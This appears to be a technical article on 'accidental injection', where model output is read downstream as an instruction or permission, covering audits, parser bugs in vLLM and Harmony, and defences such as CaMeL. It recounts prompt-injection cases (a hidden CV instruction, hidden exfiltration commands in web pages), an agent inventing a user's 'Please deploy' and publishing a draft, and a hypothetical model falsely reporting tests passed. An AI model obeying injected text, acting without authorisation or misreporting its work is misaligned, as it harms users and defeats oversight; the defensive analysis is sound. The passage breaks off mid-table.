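# Accidental injection: when one model's output triggers unintended actions in the next component

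## How model output can trigger unintended actions without an attacker

Accidental injection happens when a component of a software system treats a language model's output as an instruction, syntax or permission and does something nobody asked for, with no attacker involved. *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a small case in which Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent listed five typos, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", as if the user had replied, and published the uncorrected draft.

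### What a model reads, and what happens to its output

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and continues the sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used model library, points out that this is also true of models trained to chat. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's questions, retrieved documents, tool results and its own earlier replies as a single sequence.

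Control tokens are reserved tokens that divide that stream by marking structure, such as the start of a message or of a tool call. A role marker is a control token or plain-text tag that identifies the speaker, usually as system, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. Harmony, the format OpenAI published for its open-weight gpt-oss models, is one example. OpenAI's sample prompt is a single string that contains, in order, a system message that includes the date, a developer message with a rule (always answer in riddles) and the definitions of two tools, and the user's question about the weather in San Francisco. The string ends just after the marker for an assistant turn, and the model continues from there.

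Roles also differ in authority. In Harmony, system text ranks highest, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool text, according to the cloud company Modal. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that under this ranking a model should use the contents of a tool result but never obey them, while it should trust text under an assistant marker as its own work and continue from it. A model's output therefore already has a level of authority when the model reads it back at the next step.

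A model by itself only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around it, assembles the input, reads the reply, runs any tool calls and adds their results to the stream. A tool call is structured output, usually a tool's name and some arguments, and the harness recognises it by its form and position. In vLLM, an open-source program for running models, *harmony_utils* checks the author and recipient of each Harmony message as it turns the message into output items.

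Users can easily mistake faults in the harness for faults in the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Anthropic traced two months of complaints about Claude Code's quality to three problems in the harness. One change was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. Because of a bug, the harness kept clearing it every turn, which made the model seem forgetful.

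Some tools pass text on to an interpreter, a program that runs text as commands. The Unix shell is the usual example. A shell gives certain characters special force: a space separates one argument from the next, a semicolon ends a command, and a pair of backticks encloses a second command for the shell to run first. Suppose an agent wants to record a change to some documentation and writes this:

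``git commit -m "Document the `make clean` step"``

The agent put backticks around `make clean` to mark it as a technical term, but the shell runs it as a command and inserts its output into the message. In most projects, this command deletes compiled files. Putting a backslash before each backtick, or single quotes around the whole message, would escape the backticks so that the shell treats them as ordinary text.

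### A three-part test

A piece of model output has caused an accidental injection if all of the following hold:

1. No outsider crafted the text.
2. A receiver, meaning the component that took the text in, gave it undue force as an instruction, as syntax or as permission.
3. Nobody asked for the effect.

The commit message is a clear case of accidental injection. The agent wrote it, the shell parsed its punctuation as syntax, and nobody intended to delete the files. Dwyer's deployment also qualifies, but there text was mistaken for permission rather than syntax.

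Prompt injection doesn't count as accidental injection because an outsider crafted the text. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct attacks, which arrive in input given straight to the model, from indirect ones, which arrive in a web page, email or tool result that later enters the model's input. Either can change which tool an agent picks and what arguments it supplies. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. If the model then writes "approved" and a scheduling program books the interview, the program has acted on model output, but this is still an attack because the applicant caused the approval. An auditor therefore has to trace suspicious text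 back past the model that last wrote it.

A model's false statement becomes an accidental injection when another component treats it as permission to act. For example, a model may report that all tests passed when it never ran them, and a release script may take that report as clearance to publish. A model that gives a traveller the wrong departure time has also made an error, but this isn't accidental injection because no component acted on it.

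A well-formed but ill-judged command falls outside accidental injection, even though nobody asked for its effect either. Dwyer mentions an agent that deleted a backup file before using it. If the agent meant to delete that file, the shell ran the command as written and as planned. A tool call is meant to be an instruction, so a receiver that runs it faithfully gives it no more authority than intended. Escaping cannot fix this kind of error because the fault is in the agent's choice of action.

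A mistyped path can cause an accidental injection. Suppose an agent plans to empty `/srv/app/tmp`, but a stray space turns the path into `/srv/app /tmp`. The delete command now has two targets, one of which is the whole application. This is a malformed command, meaning output intended as a command that the receiver either cannot parse or parses as something other than what was meant. It becomes an accidental injection when it runs and has an unwanted effect. If the shell rejects it, the only result is an error to log.

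Making this distinction requires evidence of what was intended, and the best evidence is usually the agent's stated plan, compared with the user's request. Dwyer's other mishap, a deployment to the wrong project, was a malformed command if the plan named the right project but the command named another, and a bad choice by the agent if the plan itself named the wrong one.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) argues that confusion over who said what is a distinct fault, separate from hallucination and missing permission boundaries. Many readers saw no need for a separate category and replied that nobody should give an agent that much access. Dwyer is right, because although tighter permissions are worth having to limit what the invented message could do, the agent would still have mistaken its own sentence for the user's.

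### Fixed grammars and models as receivers

Shells, databases and the parsers that read tool calls follow a fixed grammar and do the same thing each time they receive the same text in the same starting state. The commit message above will run `make clean` every time, so an engineer who has saved the text can reproduce the failure, fix it and keep the example as a permanent test. Some fixes are complete, such as the parameterised database query that David C points to. It keeps the command separate from the values that go into it, so the database can never interpret those values as instructions, whatever they contain.

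When the receiver is a model, no equivalent exists. David C argues that a model only ever predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Training can teach a model to favour text under some role markers over text under others, but it does not strictly separate them. David C therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of failures, and to distrust any product that promises to stop them.

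Ye and colleagues found that the markers had little effect on which role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activations, which role surrounded each token. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% on average under the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user markers. The pattern held for other roles and models. Across four open-weight models, text that sounded like a user still registered as user text at 76–88% inside tool markers.

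The classifier's readings also predicted whether agents would follow a hidden command. Ye and colleagues gave an agent web pages to summarise and hid in them a command to send a secret file to an outside server. They kept the command fixed and varied the words around it. Some versions stated that the next text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time in the group where the command scored lowest as user text, and 70% in the group where it scored highest.

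These experiments tested attacks, so the rates don't measure how often accidents happen. The four models were also fairly small, with between 20 and 120 billion parameters. But the mechanism doesn't depend on who wrote the text or why. An agent that writes "Please deploy" in a user's voice produces the kind of cue that outweighed the markers in these experiments.

Testing is harder when failures are probabilistic. A model that misreads one message in a thousand has about a 90% chance of getting through a trial of a hundred messages without an error. Replaying a message that the model misread may well produce a correct reading, because models usually choose each token with some randomness.

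Most agents alternate between both kinds of receiver, and the remedy depends on which one failed. Dwyer first suspected that the harness had labelled the model's internal text as the user's, but readers then reported similar behaviour with other interfaces and models, which left the cause uncertain. A programmer can permanently fix a labelling bug in the harness because it is a defect in ordinary code. If the model confused the speakers despite correct labels, developers can make the confusion rarer and put a check between the model and the deployment tool. Checking the deployment call's syntax would not have helped in either case, since nothing suggests that the call was malformed.

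### How the idea developed

The idea of injection without an attacker goes back at least to June 2024, when *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications* (Willison, 2024) described a case involving retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG means searching a set of documents for passages relevant to a question and pasting them into the model's input. Someone had built a RAG demonstration on the documentation for Willison's own software, asked it for the meaning of life, and got a reply about snacks in the voice of "a witty gerbil". The release notes for version 0.4 contained a sample command, "Pretend to be a witty gerbil, say hi briefly". The search ranked passages by similarity of meaning, a method that always returns something, however poor the match, and the gerbil's remarks about snacks were apparently the closest match to the question in the documentation.

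Willison concluded that joining any texts into one prompt carries this risk, whether or not the stray instructions are deliberate. The gerbil case closely resembles accidental injection as defined here, except that a person, rather than a model, wrote the instruction, as an example for human readers.

The 2025 edition of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of the top ten risks in language-model applications (OWASP, 2024) includes a scenario with no attacker. A company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to identify applications written with AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction asks a model to polish a CV and triggers the detection.

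*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to agents, includes this distinction in its taxonomy and describes intentional and unintentional prompt injection separately. Its examples of unintentional injection are a badly worded user question that overrides the system's instructions and a long conversation whose accumulated content gradually shifts an agent's behaviour. The second example is close to accidental injection because the model itself wrote much of the chat history. The survey's discussion of attacks, but not its discussion of unintentional injection, follows model output into databases (through harmful queries that an attacker induces a model to write), into the execution of generated code, and from one agent to another.

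The current OWASP (2026) list, published in August, has no single category for accidental injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the list's definition of prompt injection covers input from legitimate users as well as from attackers. The list puts damaging actions that follow an "unexpected" or "ambiguous" output under excessive agency, and false statements that sway an automated workflow under misinformation. Improper output handling is a separate category, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Anyone searching incident records sorted by this list will need to check all four categories, and will find accidents and attacks filed together.

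## Listing the places where model output is read as an instruction

An audit for accidental injection starts by mapping every path that model text takes through the system. It's better to work from the code than from an existing architecture diagram, which usually leaves out small flows such as the error message that goes back to the model for a retry, or the summary that a later run loads. This means finding each line that receives a model's reply and following the text to everything that reads it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to record what agents do, includes these downstream readers in a proper record of a tool call, along with the tool, its schema, the argument values and the result.

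Suppose a software company uses models to handle routine support. A customer writes that exports have failed since Tuesday, and a support worker starts a run with the request "Clear the stuck exports for account 4812". A summarizer model condenses the customer's ticket. A planner model reads the request and the summary and decides what to do. It works with a database tool that runs SQL queries and a shell tool on the export server. A grading model reads the planner's closing report and outputs PASS or FAIL, and a script closes the ticket on a PASS.

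At each boundary, the auditor asks four questions:

1. What grammar does the receiver read? If the receiver is a model, the answer is ordinary language, in which any sentence could pass for an instruction.
2. What authority does the receiver give the text? The code settles this, whatever the design document intended.
3. Does an error stop the flow, or does something silently repair it?
4. Can anyone undo the effect?

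For the support system, the completed table might look like this:

| Model text and its receiver | Grammar | Authority | On an error | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary → planner | Ordinary language | A user's, because the harness pastes it into the user message | Nothing stops | Depends on what the planner does next |
| Planner's tool call → parser | JSON with a tool name and arguments | Permission to run the tool | The parser silently repairs broken JSON | Yes, until the tool runs |
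| Planner's query → database | SQL | Write access to every customer's rows | Invalid SQL stops; valid but wrong SQL runs | Only from a backup |
| Planner's command → shell | Shell syntax | The rights of the export server's service account | The shell prints an error and runs the next command | Restarts yes, deletions no |
| Notes saved by earlier runs → planner | Ordinary language | A tool result's, in theory the lowest | Nothing stops | Depends on what the planner does next |
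| Closing report → grading model | Ordinary language | Evidence that the work is done | Nothing stops | Yes, until the script acts on the verdict |
| Verdict → closing script | A search for the word PASS | Permission to close the ticket | "Does not PASS" counts as a pass | Yes, by reopening the ticket |
| Planner's reply → customer's mail program | HTML | The company's word | Unknown tags vanish | No |

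The customer's ticket also belongs on the drawing, as a route for prompt injection.

The best way to fill in the error column is to experiment, since documentation often omits repairs. The auditor can delete a closing bracket in a test copy of the system and watch what happens. A receiver that is a model won't stop with a syntax error, because ordinary language has none. The auditor also needs to read neighbouring rows together, because the effect of a silent repair at the parser depends on the next receiver. The repair would matter little if that receiver were a search box, but here it is a database with write access to every customer's records.

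### What each kind of check stops

| Check | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding for the receiver's grammar | Characters in a value that the receiver would take as syntax | Wrong values, and commands that the model writes whole | One encoder for each grammar |
| Validation against a schema | Missing fields, wrong types, unknown tools | A well-formed call with the wrong account number | Writing and updating schemas |
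| Rejection | Any fault that a validator detects, before it has an effect | Faults that no validator detects | Retries, and some abandoned tasks |
| Automatic repair | Halts over trivial faults, such as a stray comma | Its own wrong guesses | The evidence of the fault, and sometimes a wrong action |
| A separate channel for instructions | New steps that come from text in the data | Wrong values, and wrong choices among planned steps | Tasks that need the planner to see the data first |
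| Provenance labels | Values from a forbidden source in a sensitive argument | Wrong values from a permitted source | A policy for each tool, and blocked legitimate work |

Encoding only protects values that are inserted into a fixed command. A parameterised query can't help if the planner writes all of the SQL itself, and quoting a shell argument has the same limit. The remedy for the database is to replace the general tool with a narrow one, such as `cancel_exports(account_id, status)`, whose query a developer has written in advance.

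A schema can require the account number to be an integer, but 4821 passes that check even if the correct number is 4812. Schema-constrained generation, which prevents a model from producing output that breaks the schema, doesn't prevent this error either.

### How automatic repair hides a fault

Suppose the planner reaches its length limit in the middle of a tool call, and the parser receives this:

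`{"query": "DELETE FROM export_jobs WHERE status = 'stuck'`

The planner's output is cut off before `AND account_id = 4812`. A strict parser rejects the fragment because the string and the object never close. A repairing parser adds a quotation mark and a brace, which produces valid JSON containing valid SQL. The call satisfies the schema, and the database deletes every customer's stuck jobs.

The repair turned a visibly malformed command into an accidental injection. Repairing commands is especially dangerous because the end of a command often limits its effect, for example with a final condition, a file name or a `--dry-run` flag. A parser that fills a missing account field with a default can do the same damage if the default means "all accounts". Repair is reasonable only when the text can be read in just one way, such as a JSON object with blank lines around it, and even then the harness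 should log the original.

Rejecting the call and asking the model to try again can add little running time. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system in which a model acts by writing programs in Haskell, a strictly typed language. A type checker examines each program before any tool runs and returns errors to the model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and planted attacks, runs averaged 0.13 retries, which took 3.4% of the running time. Only 7 of 2,688 runs used up their retries. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare rejection with repair, so these figures show only that rejection added little time in ELBA.

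ELBA retries only after type errors, which it catches before any side effects occur. An agent that restarts after failing halfway through a live run, however, can repeat its side effects, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus*.

### OWASP's entry on output handling, without the attacker

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers model output that a system passes to other components without enough validation or sanitization. Its five examples are output passed to a shell, a browser, an SQL query, a file path or an email template. The reasoning assumes an adversary who can steer the model's output through prompts, so passing that output on resembles giving users indirect access to those components.

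All five mechanisms also work without an attacker, though the results are less dramatic. The apostrophe in the name O'Brien ends a quoted string early and breaks a query. When a reply tells a customer to open `/exports/<id>`, the mail program treats `<id>` as a tag and doesn't display it. OWASP lists six conditions that raise the impact, and only exposure to indirect prompt injection doesn't apply to accidents. The other five make accidents worse too: excess privileges, extensions that don't validate their input, missing encoding, inadequate logging and missing rate limits.

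Three of the six scenarios depend on an attacker's text. The other three don't start with an attacker, but only one is clearly accidental injection. In that one, a general-purpose model's reply goes unchecked to an extension with administrative functions, which then shuts down for maintenance. In another, a user requests a query that deletes every table and gets it. Because the user asked for that effect, the missing check concerns the user's permissions. In the third, a model recommends software packages that don't exist. The invented names are accidental, but developers can download malware only if someone has published it under those names.

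Most of OWASP's seven mitigations also apply to accidental injection, including encoding for the destination and parameterised queries, but two need adjusting. OWASP recommends monitoring for unusual patterns that might indicate exploitation, but an accident can look like ordinary traffic. It also recommends treating the model as any other user and validating what it sends to backend functions. This validation catches actions outside the planner's permissions, but this planner is allowed to cancel exports for any account.

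The larger gap is that the preventive measures protect only programs with fixed grammars. In the support system, they cover the parser, the database, the shell, the closing script and the mail program. The summary, the saved notes and the closing report are only logged.

### Intent-to-execution integrity

A broader standard comes from Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. They compare an agent to a compiler, which must preserve the meaning of a program as it translates source code into machine instructions. An agent turns a request into plans, tool calls and system operations, and it has intent-to-execution integrity if four properties hold together:

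- **Instruction integrity:** every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- **Data flow integrity:** the values in tool calls respect limits on where they came from and where they may go.
- **Judgment integrity:** adding irrelevant material to the data doesn't change the agent's decision.
- **Tool integrity:** each tool does what its documentation declares and nothing else.

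Qu and colleagues define the standard in terms of attacks, but accidents can also violate each of its properties. Dwyer's unwanted deployment broke instruction integrity, because no user had asked for it. One of their examples of a data flow violation, writing to a file path meant for reading, needs no attacker. A parser with an undocumented repair feature breaks tool integrity.

Judgment integrity requires J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where q is the request, d is the data, J is the decision and δ is any added material that leaves the correct answer unchanged. An auditor can test the grading model for this by adding a confident sentence such as "All checks completed" to the report of a failed job and seeing whether the verdict changes.

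The argument that the four properties are sufficient doesn't carry over. Qu and colleagues reason that an adversary can corrupt only the agent's reasoning, its construction of an action or the execution, and that the properties protect all three. But with no adversary involved, a planner can write account 4821 instead of 4812 and cancel the wrong customer's jobs. All four properties still hold in that case: the support worker did ask for a cancellation, no restricted data moved, no irrelevant material swayed a decision and the tool worked as documented.

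### How labels follow data

Qu and colleagues credit one design, CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), with fully enforcing instruction and data flow integrity, but neither of the other two properties. CaMeL is an information-flow design, which attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. According to *SPA* (2026), such labels can track how sensitive the data is (confidentiality) and how far to trust it (integrity). Integrity matters more for accidental injection.

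Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL works. Applied to the support ticket, the steps are:

1. A planning model reads the support worker's request and the tool descriptions, but not the ticket. It writes a Python program that fixes which tools can run and in what order.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores each tool's output in a variable, labelled with its source and permitted recipients. The planning model never sees the contents.
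3. When a step requires understanding the ticket, the program passes it to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer becomes another labelled variable.
4. Labels follow the data through each operation, so a reply built from the ticket and a database row depends on both. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), which describes a related design, states the usual rule: a combined value keeps all its sources and takes the lowest trust level among them.
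5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against that tool's policy.

Suppose the quarantined model's summary wrongly adds, "The customer has approved deleting the old export files." In the original system, the planner might treat this as permission and write a delete command. Under CaMeL, neither this sentence nor a stray instruction in a saved note can add a command, because the program has already been written. The text can still influence which branch of the program runs, so a program with the step "if the customer approved deletion, delete the files" could still delete them because of the false summary.

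Running CaMeL in each agent separately doesn't protect a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator delegated work to a database agent and a notification agent, all three running CaMeL. The orchestrator's program inserted a summary of database records into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it followed an instruction that an attacker had planted in the database and emailed private data to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. An instruction that a model invented by mistake while summarizing could reach the next agent in the same way.

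Their successor design, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into a field of instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and a field of variables, which it can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction text that depends on a tool's output. In their tests across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

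Defenses that track where text came from stop protecting a system once the tracking fails. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a string. Some systems have no such interpreter and infer the source of a text from the text itself. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that its detector missed cases in which a model had repeatedly paraphrased the source or reused it later from memory, and raised false alarms when texts merely shared a topic. The missed cases are a serious weakness for accidental injection, since summaries are paraphrases and agents often reload them later.

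### What information-flow designs cost in usefulness

A planner that can't see the data fails at some tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator delegates professional work to four other agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for the two strongest. They had set no tool policies, so these losses come only from separating the planner from the data.

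Policies add to the losses. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL against Randori, an agent written in their own language, on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and Zhou and colleagues tested CaMeL against ELBA on its Slack tasks. The table gives the range of tasks completed across models when no attack was present:

| Test | Design | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 48 runs per model | CaMeL | 32–34 | 18 |
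| Banking, 48 runs per model | Randori | Not tested | 31–36 |
| Slack, 21 tasks per model | CaMeL | 13–17 | 4–6 |
| Slack, 21 tasks per model | ELBA | 14–18 | 8–10 |

Randori did better partly because its planner can mark some data as trusted before reading it. When Garby and colleagues removed this option for two of the models, one model's score fell from 36 to 30 and the other's from 31 to 26. The option also weakens the guarantee, since the planner could mark unsafe data as trusted. ELBA lets an agent alternate between reading data and calling tools, which helps it finish tasks but takes about three times as long as CaMeL.

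Labels also accumulate, because an agent that remembers what it has read applies the most restrictive label it has encountered to everything it produces afterwards. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" without a language model, on random tasks of up to 20 tool calls. Direct links between agents reduced it, because labelled data passed through fewer intermediaries. Using more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. None of these measures eliminated label creep, and dense links leave more connections to monitor. *APPA* (2026) instead gives a blocked agent a permitted way to continue, and it retained 64.2–91% utility in 6,600 controlled trials.

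### When the trusted planner invents a value

None of this labelling would have protected account 4821. If CaMeL's planner writes the wrong number into its program, the number is a constant in trusted code, so its label records a trusted source. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* explicitly assigns the label "trusted" to trusted constants.

Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured a similar failure. In their example, a user asks an agent to email a manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The source is trusted, but the user never authorised that recipient. A check based only on provenance let through all 50 calls of this kind. Their system, IntentFlow, also checks whether the request authorised the values that decide whom or what a call reaches. It blocked all 50 calls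 and allowed all 50 legitimate tasks. Their approximation of CaMeL, which required each value to appear word for word in the request, also blocked all 50 calls but refused 16 of the legitimate tasks.

IntentFlow's result is optimistic because the synthetic test supplied the correct list of authorised values. In a separate test of network destinations, it completed only 14 of 30 legitimate tasks. That rose to 28 when it could ask the user about unresolved cases, assuming the user always answered correctly. Ameur and colleagues also left the text of messages largely unchecked.

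She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, designed a check specifically for mistakes without an attacker. Before a tool changes anything, ProvenanceGuard asks a model whether the tool suits the current step, whether each argument follows from the request or earlier results, and whether the request has only one reasonable reading. It accepts derived values, such as $1,700 for two months' rent at $850. They compared it with a single prompt asking a model to judge the action:

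| Measure, averaged over 11 models | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs missed, mostly vague requests | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Faulty runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Successful WorkBench runs interrupted | 31.2% | 13.0% |

On the four commercial models priced, ProvenanceGuard cost about 1.1 cents per case, compared with 0.3 cents for the single prompt. It took 2.9 seconds with a fast hosted model and 7.5 seconds with a small local one. It doesn't check free text, and it relies on the agent's own plan without checking it, so it can miss errors in the plan.

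If the recorded source of an argument doesn't exist, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) labels the argument unknown and treats it as hostile, which is a sensible default.

A stricter solution is to prevent the planner from typing the value. Zhou and colleagues tested this without an attacker by having agents compile bibliographies for 100 computer science topics. In ELBA, the function that writes an entry accepts only a special type of value, which only a lookup in the publication database DBLP can create. An ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or DOI wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while ELBA's agent made no such errors in 925.

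The support system could use the same method. The harness would read the account number from the support worker's request and create a reference to that account, and `cancel_exports` would accept only such references. The planner could no longer type 4821. It could still choose the wrong account if it held references to several, so the harness should create only the one the request needs.

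## Keeping tool calls well formed

A tool call passes through several programs on its way from the model to the tool, and any of them can damage it. Suppose the support system's planner runs on gpt-oss and wants to cancel the stuck exports for account 4812 with the narrow `cancel_exports` tool. In the Harmony format it would write roughly this, where the words in brackets stand for control tokens:

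`[channel] commentary to=functions.cancel_exports [format] json [message] {"account_id": 4812, "status": "stuck"} [end of call]`

The call then travels as follows:

1. Before the model writes anything, a chat template joins the conversation and the tool definitions into one string, which ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn.
2. The model continues the string one token at a time. The serving software, such as vLLM, stops it at the end-of-call token.
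3. A parser takes the tool's name from the recipient (the part after `to=`) and the arguments from the message. It returns both in a field named `tool_calls`.
4. The harness looks up the name, checks the arguments and runs the tool.

An error in the first three steps often leaves `tool_calls` empty, which is also what the harness receives when the model decides not to call anything. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, measured how many calls this can hide. With the template and parser that the documentation recommends for its model family, the small coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 0.00 on a benchmark of simple Python calls. With a template and parser made for that model, it scored 0.96. Replacing only the template or only the parser recovered none of 200 calls, while replacing both recovered 196. The server reported no errors in the runs that scored zero.

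Wang and Sang replayed 4,254 saved outputs and found no case in which the configured parser had rejected a call that was valid under its own rules. The parser was built for a different format from the one the model wrote. It's therefore worth testing every combination of model, template and parser with a request whose correct call is known, and repeating the test after each upgrade.

### Control tokens inside tool names

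The gpt-oss models sometimes write a second channel marker straight after the tool's name, where the format marker belongs. The parser then reads the name as `cancel_exports[channel]commentary`, which doesn't match any tool. In January 2026, eous (2026), in *[Bugfix] Sanitize malformed tool call recipients in Harmony parser* proposed that vLLM cut the name off at the channel marker, and reported that failures fell from about 35% to 0%. The proposal's test plan and test results are blank, so it isn't clear how many calls were involved or what counted as a failure.

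vLLM had not merged this change by March 2026, when it was still open. In February eous had given up on it and retrained gpt-oss-20b instead. A similar fix for OpenAI's own Harmony library, proposed by bbrowning, in *Strip duplicate channel markers from message headers*, was also still open in March, and one user who tried it continued to get parsing errors. bbrowning saw the fault mostly in gpt-oss-20b, often only after ten or more turns of tool use. A short test conversation would miss it.

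Other misplaced tokens have crashed the parser. *HarmonyError*, a user's post on vLLM's forum, describes benchmark runs that kept failing because the Harmony library found one control token where it expected another. The error ended the response stream.

By October 2026 vLLM had made its Harmony parser more tolerant. It skips any token that the library rejects. If the output stops mid-message, it logs a warning and returns the raw text as the final answer. If the arguments aren't valid JSON, it passes them on unchanged. It also strips a misplaced format marker from a tool's name, but leaves channel markers to the library. This tolerance keeps the server running, but the harness now has to catch the errors.

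The harness can't rely on the parser to check the name either. In code from June 2026, vLLM accepts anything after the prefix `functions.` as a function name. If the prefix is missing, one of vLLM's two interfaces checks the name against the declared tools, while the other accepts almost any name. A call with a misspelled or damaged name can therefore reach the harness looking like an ordinary call.

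### Calls that turn into text, and text after a call

A tool call can also arrive as ordinary text. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a post on the forum of the agent framework LangChain, a developer describes an agent that handled a couple of tool calls without trouble. On questions that needed about five or more, it eventually printed a raw Harmony call. The framework treated this text as the final answer and ended the run. In the support system, the call would become the planner's closing report, and the grading model would have to judge whether the job was done by reading a command that never ran.

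Streaming can also cause errors, because the parser has to interpret output that arrives in pieces. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes open-source parsers that could emit invalid calls when one piece contained more than one token. Kimi K2's control tokens leaked into the streamed reasoning and broke agent frameworks until vLLM merged a fix by jscaldwell55 (2025), in *[Bugfix][Model] Prevent special token leakage in KimiK2ToolParser streaming mode*. A parser that passes its tests on complete responses therefore needs separate tests for streaming.

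The opposite problem arises when the model keeps writing after the call should have ended. In an example from users on the discussion page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, the model had to calculate the resistance of a copper wire and an aluminium one. It wrote the first call, then a second set of arguments without a tool name, and then began explaining the answer before any tool had run. The extra text can also contain an invented tool result or a message that imitates the user.

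Stopping at the end-of-call token prevents the overrun, but it also cuts off any second call. One user asked for the weather in San Francisco and Japan and got a call only for San Francisco, although the model's reasoning had included both. Two other users removed the token from the list of stop tokens, which restored parallel calls. Their benchmark runs then frequently exceeded the model's context window, and they suspected the cause was endless tool calls or invented text. Keeping the stop token is safer, because the harness can return the first result and the model can make the second call on its next turn.

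### Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts how an engineer tried to reproduce the tool use of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test was Moonshot's own set of 4,000 requests. On the official service the model made 1,286 calls, and every one satisfied its schema. On vLLM it made 248, of which 218 were valid. The engineer found three causes:

1. **The prompt stopped too early.** Kimi's template needs a setting that adds the marker for the assistant's turn. For security, vLLM passes a template only the settings that it explicitly declares, and Kimi's template accepted this one through a catch-all parameter. vLLM dropped the setting without an error. The model therefore continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a reply.
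2. **An empty message became visible code.** vLLM converted empty text in earlier messages into a list, but the template expected a string. It pasted `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]` into the prompt, where the model read it as part of the conversation.
3. **The parser rejected unusual call IDs.** Kimi's format requires IDs such as `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes wrote `search:2`. The parser tried to split the ID at the full stop, failed and discarded the whole call. The model tended to write such IDs when the conversation history already contained some from another system.

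The engineer isolated the first cause by building the prompt separately and sending it to a lower-level interface that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared, which ruled out the model as their cause. Moonshot then corrected the template to declare the missing setting and handle both strings and lists. It also recommends rewriting old IDs into the standard format before passing them to the model, as its official service does.

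| Measure | Before the fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Calls emitted | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 218 | 1,007 |
| Calls with schema errors | 30 | 318 |
| Valid calls as a share of the official service's 1,286 | 17% | 78% |
| Schema errors as a share of calls emitted | 12% | 24% |

(The post's text gives 971 valid calls after the fixes, but its results table and Moonshot's both give 1,007.)

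The 17% is the number of valid calls as a share of the calls the official service made on the same requests, so missing calls lower it. The 12% is the schema error rate among the 248 calls that did appear. A team that monitored only schema errors would have seen 12% while most calls were missing, and then seen the rate double as the system improved.

The 17% is a ratio of two totals, so a system could reach 100% by making the right number of calls on the wrong requests. Moonshot's test therefore also checks whether each request led to a call on both services. It computes precision (the share of the tested service's calls that the official service also made) and recall (the share of the official service's calls that the tested service also made), then combines them into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. After the fixes, vLLM scored 83.57%. Because the model's choices vary between runs, Moonshot's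 own service averages only 84% when compared with itself, so vLLM was now calling tools on the right requests about as consistently as the official service.

The remaining problem was that the model sometimes called tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an undeclared tool. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

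### Comparing providers and separating the faults

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* applied the same test to companies that host its models. These are some of the results for the September version of Kimi K2, measured on November 15, 2025:

| Service | Calls emitted | Calls that satisfied the schema | F1 against the official service |
|---|---|---|---|
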